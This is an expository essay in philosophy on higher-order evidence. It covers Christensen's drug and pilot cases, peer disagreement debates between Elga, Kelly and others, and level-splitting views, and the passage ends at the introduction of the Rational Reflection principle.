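# Higher-order evidence: how evidence about your own reliability should change belief

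## What evidence about your own reliability is, and why Christensen says you must set reasons aside

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well you have reasoned, or can reason, about a question. A doctor has such evidence about her diagnoses when she realises that she has not slept for a day and a half, as does a manager who learns that he tends to overrate men's CVs. Neither fact is about any patient or applicant, yet both seem to be reasons to be less confident. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, took up the subject under this name in the 2000s, following a debate about disagreement between equally competent people. The worry that one's own reasoning may be unreliable is much older. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, quotes Descartes, who rejected every proof he had accepted because people make mistakes even in simple geometry and he judged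 himself as prone to error as anyone.

The standard example, from Adam Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008), is a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices her altitude, which puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair judgement while the sufferer still feels clear-headed. In DiPaolo's version (*Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, 2016), a full tank lasts 20,000 miles and hers is three-quarters full, so she has fuel for 15,000 miles. Hawaii was 16,000 miles from her starting point and she has flown 5,000, so she has 11,000 to go and her conclusion is correct. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot also knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time. Elga holds that she should become much less confident of reaching Hawaii, even if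 the thin air has not affected her and her arithmetic is flawless.

Her gauge readings are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel, while the altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether she has read and combined the figures properly. Philosophers measure confidence as a credence, a number from 0 to 1, and hers may have been 0.99 before she looked at the altimeter. Defeat is the loss of justification for a belief because of something newly learned. The altitude has defeated her credence if she is no longer justified in it after looking.

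Some philosophers use the term more widely. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye lists four kinds of evidence that go by the name: evidence about whether a belief is rational, whether the believer is reliable, what evidence the believer has, and what that evidence supports. The altitude bears on the pilot's rationality and reliability, but it doesn't change what her gauges show or what follows from the readings. The puzzle is that she seems obliged to doubt that she has enough fuel even though the figures still add up to enough.

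### The resident, the restaurant and the coffee

David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) starts from the observation that thinkers are fallible in two ways, because they have limited information and because they mishandle the information they have. A new forecast may lower your credence that tomorrow will be sunny without suggesting that you ever reasoned badly. If you learn instead that your own predictions have always been too optimistic, your credence should also fall, but this evidence bears on the weather only by showing that you have been predicting it badly.

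In one of Christensen's cases, a medical resident makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment, and a nurse points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The resident becomes less confident, pending a careful recheck. In another case, two friends who always split the restaurant bill and tip 20% work out their shares in their heads, as they have for years. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often when they disagreed in the past, and neither seems unusually tired or has drunk more than usual. He thinks the friend who got $43 should end up about equally confident in the two figures.

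Christensen rests most of his argument on a stranger case. You volunteer to test a drug that severely impairs people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. It affects 80% of people, who then almost always give wrong answers while feeling normal, and you have watched videos of them insisting on absurd answers. You drink a coffee while reading the consent form, then try a practice question. You are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and asked what must be true. You correctly answer that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell you that the drug was in the coffee.

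Christensen holds that your confidence should drop sharply, even if you belong to the immune 20% and reasoned perfectly. He asks doubters whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on your answer, and whether, if the question had been the right dose for a critically ill patient, you could decently write the prescription without asking someone to check it. Not everyone he has talked to agrees. Some say you should be no more than 20% confident, which is the figure you get by treating yourself as a random subject with a one-in-five chance of immunity. Others say you should stay fully confident, and others fall somewhere in between.

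### Why a red light is different

Higher-order evidence seems to fit a category that philosophers already had. John Pollock used the term "undercutting defeater" for evidence that weakens the connection between your other evidence and your conclusion, without being evidence that the conclusion is false. For example, you believe that a wall is red because it looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but you can no longer tell from how it looks. Learning about the hypoxia or the coffee also weakens your support for a conclusion without being evidence that it is false.

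Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that higher-order evidence differs from ordinary undercutting evidence such as the red light. The red light leaves intact the general connection between looking red and being red, and shows only that you cannot rely on it here. Higher-order evidence suggests that there was never any connection between the evidence and the conclusion. Christensen agrees that the two sorts of defeat differ but thinks Feldman has misidentified the difference. Suppose a witness saw a yellow Hummer on a murder victim's street, and you suspect Jocko because he drives one. Then you learn that Jocko's Hummer was repossessed a month before the crime and that he now drives a beige Hyundai. This is ordinary undercutting, yet no general connection between yellow Hummers at crime scenes and Jocko's guilt survives it.

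His own account depends on whether the original evidence still supports the conclusion. Suppose you are on Jocko's jury and the case against him is very strong, including footage in which he seems to brag about the killing. If you learn that he has an identical twin who shares all the traits that tied him to the crime, the evidence supports his guilt less well than it did. You can still weigh all of it, and doing so leads you to a lower credence. If you learn instead that someone has slipped you a drug that distorts judgements about what explains what, the case against Jocko is as strong as before. Ye makes the same point with fingerprints. A detective who hears that somebody planted them should stop thinking that the suspect's guilt best explains them, but hearing that she herself is drugged gives her no ground for that change of view.

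DiPaolo points out two further differences. Learning about the red light doesn't suggest that your earlier belief that the wall was red was irrational, but learning about hypoxia does suggest that the pilot's belief was faulty from the start. The altitude would also have given her just as much reason to doubt her conclusion if she had decided that she was short of fuel, whereas the red light gives a reason for doubt only to someone who thinks the wall is red.

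Oddly, higher-order evidence can also affect one person and not another who knows the same facts. Your friend may know everything you know about Ferdinand and the coffee, but you should become less confident in the answer and she should not, because she didn't drink it. We ordinarily think that what a fact supports can depend on a person's background beliefs but not on who the person is. You could keep this view by counting "I drank the coffee" as part of your evidence. Christensen doesn't object, but he says this acknowledges the oddity without removing it. The same oddity is a problem for conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that your new credence should equal your old credence given what you have learned. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains that this is because a pilot still on the ground would not count the later state of her brain as relevant to how far her fuel will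 go.

### The argument for bracketing

So far it may seem that you could weigh the news about the coffee alongside the puzzle, as you would weigh any two pieces of evidence. Christensen argues that you cannot, and that you must put some of your reasons aside. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The facts of the puzzle are not in doubt, and they entail that Ferdinand is not a bull. No further information can weaken an entailment, so they support your answer as strongly after the news as before.
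2. Suppose that you may give those facts their full weight. Then you may be extremely confident of your answer, coffee or no coffee.
3. You know that susceptible people almost always answer wrongly. If your answer is right, you are almost certainly not susceptible.
4. So you may be extremely confident that you are immune.
5. But it would be absurd to become confident of your immunity in this way.
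6. So you may not give the facts their full weight. To some extent you must set them aside, although you still have them and they are conclusive.

He calls this setting aside "bracketing". His argument depends on the claim that it would be absurd to infer that you are immune, and he supports that claim with the videos. In them, many of the susceptible subjects also insist that they must be immune, because they can just see that their answers are correct. You would be right and they would be wrong, but you would be arguing exactly as they do. Someone who thinks that being right is enough of a difference can reject the argument at this point, and Christensen has only the bet and the prescription to offer in reply.

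The inference to immunity begs the question, because it answers a doubt about a piece of reasoning with that same reasoning. But it isn't circular in the classic sense, in which a premise's plausibility depends on the conclusion. Your premises are the puzzle, the answer you gave and the known effects of the drug, and none of them presupposes that you are immune. Nor is it rule-circular, which would mean using a rule of inference that is reliable only if the conclusion is true. The logic you applied to Ferdinand is sound whatever was in the coffee. Christensen concludes that higher-order evidence calls for a separate prohibition, in addition to the familiar ones on circular reasoning.

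Whiting wonders how anyone could follow the requirement to bracket the clues. You can raise your arm because someone offers you £100, but you can't raise it for non-financial reasons in order to get the £100. If bracketing means basing a belief on something other than the clues because of what you have learned about yourself, it seems just as impossible. One reply is that after learning this about yourself, you are in no position to use the clues competently, so you no longer possess them as evidence in the relevant sense. Whiting is not convinced by this either, because a tennis player can win a point with an expert slice even while her reliable coach is shouting for a lob.

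### What exactly to leave out

Philosophers have tried to formulate this prohibition as a principle called Independence. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives a simple version for disagreements. When you judge how much credit someone's opinion deserves, in order to decide whether to revise your own, you must not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own opinion. In the restaurant case, you may not reason that because the answer is $43 and your friend got $45, she made a mistake and you can ignore her. A layman who reasoned this way could dismiss any number of experts. Likewise, the pilot may not cite her calculation as proof that the altitude has not affected her. Thomas Kelly objects that nobody should ignore evidence, but even those who accept Independence find it hard to say what they should ignore.

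Christensen's *Formulating Independence* shows that you should set aside the direct bearing of the first-order evidence on the disputed question, but not the evidence itself. Suppose you and a friend disagree about how much you owe on tonight's bill. The bill contains three 7s, and you know that your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them. You should therefore stay closer to your own figure, which you could not do if you had to ignore the numbers on the bill.

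Setting aside only your own train of thought is not enough either. Christensen imagines Alicia, who learns two facts about who was born in May and infers a third claim with credence 0.99. She then discovers that she has taken a drug that makes her confident conclusions on such problems wrong 30% of the time. If she ignores only her own train of thought, she still has the two facts, which entail the claim, so a credence near 1 is still rational. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, finds a similar ambiguity in the simple version, where "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean a type of reasoning or a single instance of it. Alicia has to set aside the support that the facts give to the claim and regard herself as a kind of measuring device. She should adopt a credence of about 0.7, because that is how likely the claim is given that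 someone in her condition became very confident of it. The correction can also go upwards. A hiker who gives rain a credence of 0.5, and then learns that she is habitually too hopeful about the weather, should raise it.

People often learn of their unreliability before they have formed any opinion, so Christensen's last version doesn't rely on an initial credence. The starting point is the credence that your first-order evidence would make rational by its direct bearing on the proposition alone. You then set that bearing aside and consider how likely the proposition is, given that a thinker relevantly like you arrived at that credence. Your final credence should reflect this likelihood and, on the view Christensen favours, equal it.

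This wording handles some counterexamples that Andrew Moon raised against earlier versions in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). In one, as Christensen retells it, a source whom Boris knows to be reliable tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn then denies that Peggy is there. Boris seems entitled to dismiss the denial, though doing so apparently relies on the disputed belief that Peggy is there. But he can also dismiss it without that belief, using the fact that a reliable source told him both things.

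It works less well when the doubt spreads to the assessment of reliability itself. Isaac is convinced that his country's president is a habitual liar, and he knows that he loathes the man. The loathing gives him reason to distrust his verdict on the president. It also gives him reason to distrust his estimate of his own fairness and that of the people who disagree with him. Christensen thinks Isaac's credence should be lower because of this, but admits that he does not know how to work out how much lower, or whether the doubts ever end.

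### The cost

Bracketing can conflict with respect for logic. If you see that some undoubted facts entail a conclusion, respect for logic requires you to believe it, but once you know about the coffee, respect for your own fallibility requires you to hold back. Even a flawless reasoner could face this conflict. She could receive strong, misleading evidence that she had taken the drug, and she would then have to doubt a conclusion whose proof she fully grasped. Christensen calls such evidence "rationally toxic", meaning that whoever has it is bound to fall short of some rational ideal. He still thinks lowering your confidence is the best response, even though something is wrong with the belief you end up with. He accepts this because nobody has a guarantee of having reasoned well. The nurse's remark leaves a resident whose diagnosis was sound worse off, but it may save the patient of a resident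 who made a mistake.

One might object that the best response cannot violate any ideal. If a single rule gave the right credence for every possible body of evidence, including news about drugs, anyone who followed it would by definition be beyond reproach. Christensen answers with a comparison from ethics. Keeping a promise can conflict with relieving suffering, and though a rule may pick out the best act in such a case, that does not show that the promise counted for nothing. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, rejects the supposed ideal itself. He argues that ideal rationality does not require certainty about logical facts, because that requirement can conflict with the requirement to proportion belief to the evidence.

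Whiting instead objects that if you are rationally required to do two incompatible things, you ought to do something you cannot do, and many philosophers deny that this is possible. Calling someone irrational is also a criticism, and it seems unfair to criticise a person who could not have met both requirements. Whiting does not regard these points as decisive. They are weaker objections to Christensen's 2010 paper than to a theory of strict requirements, because Christensen speaks there mostly of ideals, and a person can fall short of an ideal without being to blame.

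## Whether to move toward an equally qualified person who disagrees

Disagreement is a common source of evidence about your own reliability. If you and a friend calculate the same figure from a bill, and you get $43 while she gets $45, you have reason to suspect that you made a mistake, even though she has told you nothing new about the bill. Philosophers call her your epistemic peer if she is as well informed as you are, and as likely to be right, on the question at issue. Conciliationists hold that you should become less confident when a peer disagrees with you, while defenders of steadfast views hold that you may sometimes remain just as confident.

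### The equal weight view

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) presents the best-known form of conciliationism, the equal weight view. Suppose you have worked out an answer and then learn that an advisor disagrees. On this view, your new probability that you are right should equal your prior probability of being right, conditional on the circumstances of the disagreement. The prior is the probability you held before you thought the question through and heard the advisor's answer. The circumstances include whatever you have since learned about how the two of you reached your answers. For example, suppose the weather turned hot while you were both working, and you were already 80% confident that the advisor would be the one to go wrong in a hot-weather disagreement. You should then be 80% confident that she has gone wrong this time.

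"Prior" does not strictly mean earlier in time, since you may have made up your mind years before you met this friend. In that case, Elga asks whom you would expect to be right if you set aside your reasoning about the question and what you know of hers. This is how Independence enters his view. The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you drank or how sure each of you felt, but not the steps of your calculation. If they included those steps, you would have to redo the sum to apply the rule, and the rule would amount to ordinary conditionalization.

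We can calculate how far the view requires you to move in the restaurant case. Suppose that each diner gets the right share 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers never match. Both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they disagree the other 19% of the time. You alone are right 9% of the time, your friend alone is right 9% of the time, and you are both wrong 1% of the time. Once you hear her say $45, the probability that $43 is correct falls from 90% to 0.09/0.19, or about 47%. Her figure is equally likely to be correct, and there is about a 5% chance that you are both wrong. This is also why an actual disagreement matters more than the knowledge that someone could disagree, a point that Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, takes from Carey. Your original 90% already allowed for the possibility that your friend would reach a different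 figure.

In one version of the case, you calculate that each share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend calculates $280. It seems silly to treat the two answers alike, and Elga agrees. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in most disagreements where her answer struck you as insane, so the conditional clause lets you favour your own. But if your answer strikes her as equally insane, and each of you has had to back down about half the time in past disagreements of this kind, you should think the two answers equally likely to be right.

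Elga's main argument for the view concerns track records. You and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and you start out thinking her as good a judge as you are. Suppose that whenever you disagreed you could be 70% confident that she was the one mistaken. After enough disagreements you would be extremely confident that you had the better record, and therefore that you were the better judge, although you had only compared her verdicts with your own. Elga calls this absurd, and thinks it just as absurd if you really were the better judge.

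One objection is that the view would leave people with no convictions, since on most political and philosophical questions some intelligent, well-informed friend disagrees. Elga replies that such friends are seldom peers in his sense. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights are basic to ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about this one. You might object that Ann should treat all these questions as one dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of them. Elga answers that so little of her outlook would then remain that there would be no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Ann can therefore keep her convictions, but the rule doesn't settle how she should respond to her deepest disagreements.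 Elga also accepts that, in practice, people will defer most to those who already share their views.

### Kelly's total evidence view

Thomas Kelly started out much further from Elga. In a 2005 paper he argued that when two peers disagree, which of them is being reasonable typically depends on which has weighed the shared evidence correctly. He moved some way towards the conciliationists in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011, first published 2010), and one of its cases shows why. A mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and is practically certain of it, but one colleague after another independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain, even though the proof is sound. The first colleague's verdict must then count for something too, because if she could reasonably stay just as confident after hearing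 it, she could do the same after the next verdict and every one after that.

Kelly still rejects equal weight. In one of his cases, two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, so splitting the difference would put both at 0.5. Kelly accepts that both should move, but finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one made a mistake. In another case, the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and they split the difference at 0.8. If that makes 0.8 the reasonable credence, two people who both misread the evidence can become rational by averaging their credences.

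Kelly argues that if the opinions of four peers settle what it is rational to believe, and so do the opinions of three or two, it seems arbitrary to deny the same of one person's opinion. But then someone who misjudges the evidence and arrives at a credence of 0.7 would be rational to hold that credence simply because it is her opinion. Kelly also asks why opinions should displace all other evidence. A forecaster's expectation of rain is evidence of rain because the two reliably go together, and red litmus paper is evidence of acid for the same reason. It would be odd to ignore the litmus paper whenever two people had an opinion about the liquid.

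On Kelly's own total evidence view, the right response depends on the original evidence together with the opinions people have formed from it. In the case of 0.2 and 0.8, the two opinions together move the rational credence towards the middle, but the original evidence still counts, so both people should end up between 0.2 and 0.5. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more, until the original evidence hardly matters. Kelly adds that this holds only if the peers reached their opinions independently. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Students who have picked up a view from their teacher add little to the evidence that the teacher's opinion already gives.

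Elga's argument from track records works against anyone who favours their own verdict in every disagreement. It does not refute Kelly's view, which favours whichever verdict the evidence supports, and that will often be the friend's. It is harder for Kelly to explain how anyone could use his advice. The person at 0.8 believes that the evidence supports her verdict, so she will take Kelly to be telling her to stay near 0.8. Kelly can reply that he is describing what it is rational to believe, and that someone who has misread the evidence may well misjudge that too.

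### Christensen's reply

Christensen agrees with Kelly that the two people who settle on 0.8 are not rational, but denies that conciliationists must say otherwise. Conciliating is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, but it doesn't correct earlier mistakes in assessing the rest. The person who moves from 0.2 to 0.5 has responded correctly to all her evidence, including a peer's opinion that happened to be misleading. The person who moves from 0.8 to 0.5 has responded correctly to the disagreement but misread the original evidence, so his credence is still less rational than hers.

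Kelly found this puzzling, because the two now have the same evidence and the same credence. Christensen answers that the evidence bears on them differently, because other people's opinions can serve as a check on your reasoning in a way that your own cannot. If you get 43 in your head, noticing that you got 43 gives you no new reason to trust the answer, but hearing that a reliable friend got 43 does. For the person at 0.2, the original evidence favours 0.2 and her peer's opinion pulls her up to 0.5. For the person at 0.8, both the evidence and his peer's opinion favour 0.2, so nothing supports his stopping at 0.5. An outsider who knew the evidence and both opinions should end up below 0.5, and Kelly thinks everyone else should too.

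This answers the charge that conciliationists throw the original evidence away. The remaining dispute is over how far the person who made no mistake should move, and Kelly's cases don't settle it. They show that the two people differ in rationality, which Christensen can now explain without giving up equal weight.

### Very confident peers

Splitting the difference is only a rough version of equal weight, and it gives the wrong result when people are very confident. Suppose you are 0.92 confident of something, having allowed for your own tendency to make mistakes, and a peer independently arrives at 0.91. Averaging the two figures would make you slightly less confident. Christensen thinks you should become more confident, because the peer's judgment is further evidence that you are right.

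Averaging also responds too little to differences between extreme probabilities. If you are at 0.1, the average is about 0.55 whether your peer is at 0.99 or 0.9999, though her odds would be 99 to 1 in the first case and 9,999 to 1 in the second. You could instead multiply the odds, as Bayes's theorem requires if you both started from even odds and then relied on separate evidence. Two people at 0.92 and 0.91 would then rise to about 0.99, as Christensen's example seems to call for. But peers usually share their evidence, so multiplying counts it twice. It also gives too much influence to whoever is most confident, since someone at 0.9999 would move you from 0.1 to about 0.999. Elga's version avoids both rules by treating your peer's confidence as one of the circumstances. You ask how often people like her are right when they are that sure, which may be much less often than they think.

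Averaging can make your credences inconsistent. Justin reports an argument by Jehle and Fitelson about people who are peers on some propositions but not on others. Suppose that exactly one of four possibilities must be true, and that you give them credences of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If someone who is your peer only on the first possibility gives it 0.2, averaging lowers your credence in it to 0.3, and your four credences then add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Jehle and Fitelson suggest also adjusting the other credences by as little as consistency requires, so the problem is an objection to simple averaging but does not refute conciliationism.

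Great confidence can sometimes justify standing firm. Suppose you work out the bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, yet she announces $45. Most people feel that you should hardly change your mind, and Christensen thinks this is consistent with Independence, although it looks like an exception. Honest mistakes almost never survive so much checking, so the likeliest explanation is something strange, such as one of you joking, lying or having a psychotic episode. You can rule out most of these for yourself but not for her. If, to use made-up figures, one careful answer in a million is wrong and one friend in a thousand is joking, jokes account for about 99.8% of such disagreements. You could have reasoned this way before you saw the bill, so you are not relying on your sum to dismiss hers. When you both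 do the sum once in your heads, ordinary mistakes are far more common than jokes, so this reasoning gives you almost no support for standing firm.

### Must there be only one rational answer?

Kelly thinks that anyone who accepts equal weight must also accept uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a proposition rational. Permissivists deny uniqueness. Suppose your credence is 0.7 and that of a peer with the same evidence is slightly lower, and each of you has always regarded the other's credence as perfectly reasonable. Kelly sees no reason for either of you to change your credence when you meet. A conciliationist could reply that the case is impossible because only one of the credences can be rational. But uniqueness is a very strong claim, and many Bayesians, who allow people to start from different probabilities, reject it. Kelly rejects it too, though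 he grants it for the sake of argument in his other cases.

The best-known argument for the uniqueness thesis comes from Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), although Kelly notes that White stops short of endorsing the thesis. Suppose the evidence in a trial made it equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty and to believe that he is innocent. A juror could then skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so it's hard to see what she would lose. Since forming a belief this way is plainly arbitrary, White suggests that the evidence cannot permit both.

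Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reply that people weigh evidence by different epistemic standards, for instance in how much they value simple explanations. The juror trusts her own standards to lead her to the truth. If they favour guilt, she has reason not to take a pill that might make her believe the defendant is innocent, even though someone with other standards could rationally believe that. This answers White, but it helps the juror less when she disagrees with a peer. If she has good reason to think the peer's standards lead to the truth as often as hers do, she can no longer prefer her own as more accurate.

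That is close to Christensen's reason, in *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* (2016), for thinking that conciliationism doesn't depend on uniqueness. Justin explains it by distinguishing peers in rationality from peers in accuracy. Two forecasters who start from different assumptions might both reason flawlessly, with one giving rain a credence of 0.9 and the other 0.3. If their records are equally good, you have no reason to prefer either forecast, even if neither forecaster has been irrational. This also gives Kelly's two peers a reason to move. If we score forecasts by the square of their distance from the truth, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the mean of their two scores. The peers can therefore agree that both credences were reasonable and still expect to gain by meeting in the middle.

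### Conciliating about conciliationism

Philosophers disagree about disagreement, and this gives critics an argument that Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, sets out in three steps:

1. If people who regard each other as peers find that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it.
2. People who regard each other as peers disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

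The first step is conciliationism itself, applied to outright belief. The second is hard to deny. One could deny that the opponents are peers, but Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that Kelly's different conclusion can't be enough to show that he is not a peer. Elga's own view rules out that inference, because it makes Kelly's status as a peer depend on what you thought of his judgement before the disagreement.

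The conclusion shows only that conciliationism's defenders should stop believing it, not that it is false. Elga (2010) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that the view has a deeper problem, because a fully general conciliatory rule can give incoherent advice. He compares it to a magazine that rates both toasters and consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also tells readers to trust a rival instead, and the rival recommends a different toaster, readers cannot follow all of its advice. Similarly, a rule that makes you conciliate about the rule itself can require you both to follow it and to adopt another. Elga therefore exempts disagreement about disagreement, and argues that every fundamental rule must exempt itself in this way.

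The exemption restores consistency, but it fits badly with the reason for conciliating, which is that you might have reasoned badly and a peer's opinion is a check on that. Philosophers can reason badly about disagreement as easily as about a restaurant bill. Christensen rejects the exemption on similar grounds. In *Akratic (epistemic) modesty* (2021), he argues that a principle can bind people who rationally doubt it. Suppose the philosophical debate has left you only half convinced of conciliationism, and then your friend announces $45. If conciliationism is true, you should still drop to about 47%, because being unsure whether a rule is correct doesn't release you from it. The drawback is epistemic akrasia, since you may end up with a credence that you think your evidence probably doesn't support.

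Dixon thinks that no reply of this sort can help, because philosophers will disagree about the reply as well. They have already disputed Elga's exemption, the suggestion that the equal weight view is obvious, and Will Fleisher's proposal that conciliationists could "endorse" their theory for research without believing it. By their own principle, conciliationists must suspend belief in each defence as soon as a peer rejects it. Dixon expects these disputes to continue indefinitely, since philosophers rarely reach consensus, and concludes that everyone should regard conciliationism as probably false.

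That last step goes too far. Peer disagreement removes the justification for believing conciliationism only if something like conciliationism is true, so the argument gives its opponents no new reason to think it false. And the principle in Dixon's first step leads its defenders to suspend belief, not to disbelieve.

Justin replies that the argument loses much of its force if we think in credences. Someone with credence 0.9 in conciliationism who averages with a peer at 0.5 ends up at 0.7 and may still count as believing it. If eight philosophers were at 0.8 and two were at 0.1, the average would be 0.66. Dixon anticipates such cases and considers them unlikely outliers. Justin has shown that a conciliatory view need not undermine itself, but whether it does depends on how opinion divides, and he describes its reception as largely negative. If the average were 0.4, conciliationists who averaged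 would have to think their view more likely false than true. They could then keep splitting the difference over restaurant bills only if Christensen is right that a rule can bind people who doubt it.

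## Whether your beliefs must match your view of your own reasoning

If a rule about disagreement can bind people who doubt it, other rules may too. The rules of arithmetic may still bind a pilot who has reason to doubt her arithmetic, in which case she should go on believing that she has enough fuel. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues for a conclusion of this kind in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*. She thinks no satisfactory theory of justification can include systematic defeat by higher-order evidence.

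### When correct rules conflict

Lasonen-Aarnio starts from the common view that a belief is justified if it comes from following a correct epistemic rule, which pairs circumstances with the beliefs you should hold in them. Ordinary defeat fits this view well. For example, a sensible rule for perception is to believe that things are as they look, unless you have reason to think that looks are unreliable in your situation. If you learn that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red, the exception applies.

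Now suppose it looks to you as if it is snowing, and you are wrongly but credibly told that you have taken a drug that makes you misjudge how things look to you. You have no reason to think that looks are a bad guide to the weather, so the exception doesn't apply, and the rule still calls for believing that it is snowing. Anyone who thinks the news about the drug defeats your belief must therefore hold that a justified belief needs more than a correct rule behind it. You must also lack strong evidence that the belief is flawed.

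This extra condition is a problem for defenders of defeat, who usually say that you should now suspend judgement about the snow. Suspending judgement is justified only if some correct rule permits or requires it, but the perception rule is still correct and still requires belief. You could add an exception for drugs to the perception rule, but you might then get evidence that you are misapplying the longer rule, and you would need another exception for that.

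A single rule that gave the right response to every possible situation would end the series. Lasonen-Aarnio calls it the "Über-rule", a name she borrows from Christensen. She imagines you looking at a chart of its recommendations when a trustworthy oracle says that the entry for your present situation is wrong. A defender could reply that the rule is undefined there, and she does not dispute this. Her main objection is that nobody could state the rule in finite, informative terms, so it could hardly guide anyone. It would also imply that modus ponens, the inference from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", was never a correct rule, since there are situations in which you should not use it.

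Christensen comes close to accepting that the rules conflict, but he says lowering your confidence is still the best response. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it the best. Neither the perception rule nor the rule about flawed beliefs determines which takes priority, and a further rule giving priority to suspension would just be another conflicting rule. So Christensen needs a ranking of the rules. But you could also get evidence that the ranking is wrong, or that you are likely to misapply it. If the ranking is immune to such evidence, it is an Über-rule at a higher level. If it isn't, you need a ranking of rankings, and so on.

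She concludes that a belief can be rational even when you have strong evidence that it is not. Perhaps you should believe that you ought to change your mind, but it doesn't follow that you ought to change it.

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, is willing to accept the endless exceptions. In his example, Suzy infers q by modus ponens and then hears that she has taken a drug that impairs simple deductions. A version of modus ponens with one layer of exceptions requires her to stop believing q. She needs another layer only if she gets evidence against that version, which would be very unusual. If someone tells her, without saying why, that the one-layer version is wrong, she can't tell whether it has too many exceptions or too few. Skipper thinks there may be no fact about what she should then believe.

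He also denies that conflicting rules create conflicting obligations. On the theory with the added condition, a belief is never rational just because it comes from a correct rule. Once you hear about the drug, under the perception rule you should still believe, but you are no longer obliged to follow that rule. This is the more damaging reply, because it relies only on the theory that Lasonen-Aarnio constructs for her opponents. The reply doesn't cover her most extreme case, in which you learn that you will almost certainly make a mistake whatever attitude you adopt, even if you suspend judgement.

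The complaint about guidance is also open to challenge. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, points out that a theory of what makes beliefs justified need not help anyone form justified beliefs, just as a theory of knowledge need not help anyone acquire knowledge. He thinks the oracle case assumes something impossible, because if the oracle credibly denies that your belief is justified, her denial defeats the belief. The Über-rule therefore does not recommend the belief in a situation that includes her denial.

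Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that a pilot who ignores the altimeter is doing something wrong. In later work she explains this by distinguishing the pilot's belief from the disposition behind it. The belief fits the evidence, but a tendency to hold on to beliefs despite such warnings will mislead her when she really has reasoned badly. Part of the dispute is then about whether "rational" should mean fitting the evidence or coming from a good disposition. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that "ought" refers to different things in different contexts, so different answers can be true. But a pilot deciding whether to turn back can't tell whether she has reasoned badly, and she needs a disposition that works in both cases.

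### Believing what you think is unsupported

On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, a form of level-splitting, first-order evidence settles what you should believe about the world, and higher-order evidence settles only what you should believe about your own reasoning. Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrates level-splitting with a case from Sophie Horowitz. Sam, a police detective, correctly works out from the clues that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague then reminds him that he is very short of sleep, which has often led him to make mistakes. According to level-splitters, Sam should remain confident that Lucy did it, but should also think that his confidence is unjustified. This respects all his evidence but leaves him epistemically akratic. Michael Titelbaum also rejects defeat, but he does not accept this akrasia. He holds that a rational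 person is never mistaken about what rationality requires in a given situation, so Sam should remain confident and keep thinking that the clues support his conclusion.

Horowitz objected in 2014 that if akrasia is rational once, it should be rational many times in a row. Suppose a pilot does a fuel calculation on each of twenty flights. Each time, she learns that pilots at her altitude do no better than chance, but she keeps a credence of 0.99 in her answer. If she treats the answers as independent, she should be about 82% confident that she got all twenty right, whereas a pilot who was guessing would have less than one chance in a million of doing so. She can then conclude, without having checked any answer against a fuel tank, that thin air doesn't affect her.

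Elga used the same device against people who favour their own verdicts on horse races. The device is at least as awkward for level-splitters, because they say that each of the pilot's twenty beliefs is justified, and she only has to count them. They could reply that she is again showing a bad disposition. They would still have to explain why she may believe each answer but not what the answers jointly imply about her.

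Staffel tries to avoid akrasia by distinguishing settled conclusions from the provisional attitudes people have while they are still thinking. Two diners who disagree about their shares are no longer justified in treating the question as settled. They may divide their confidence between the two figures while they redo the sum, but neither would regard that as a final answer. This describes the diners well, as it does the resident who rechecks a diagnosis, but it helps the pilot less because she may have to act before she can recheck anything.

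### The unmarked clock

If akrasia is irrational, there should be a principle linking your credence in a proposition to your opinion about what credence is rational. An obvious candidate is Rational Reflection:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

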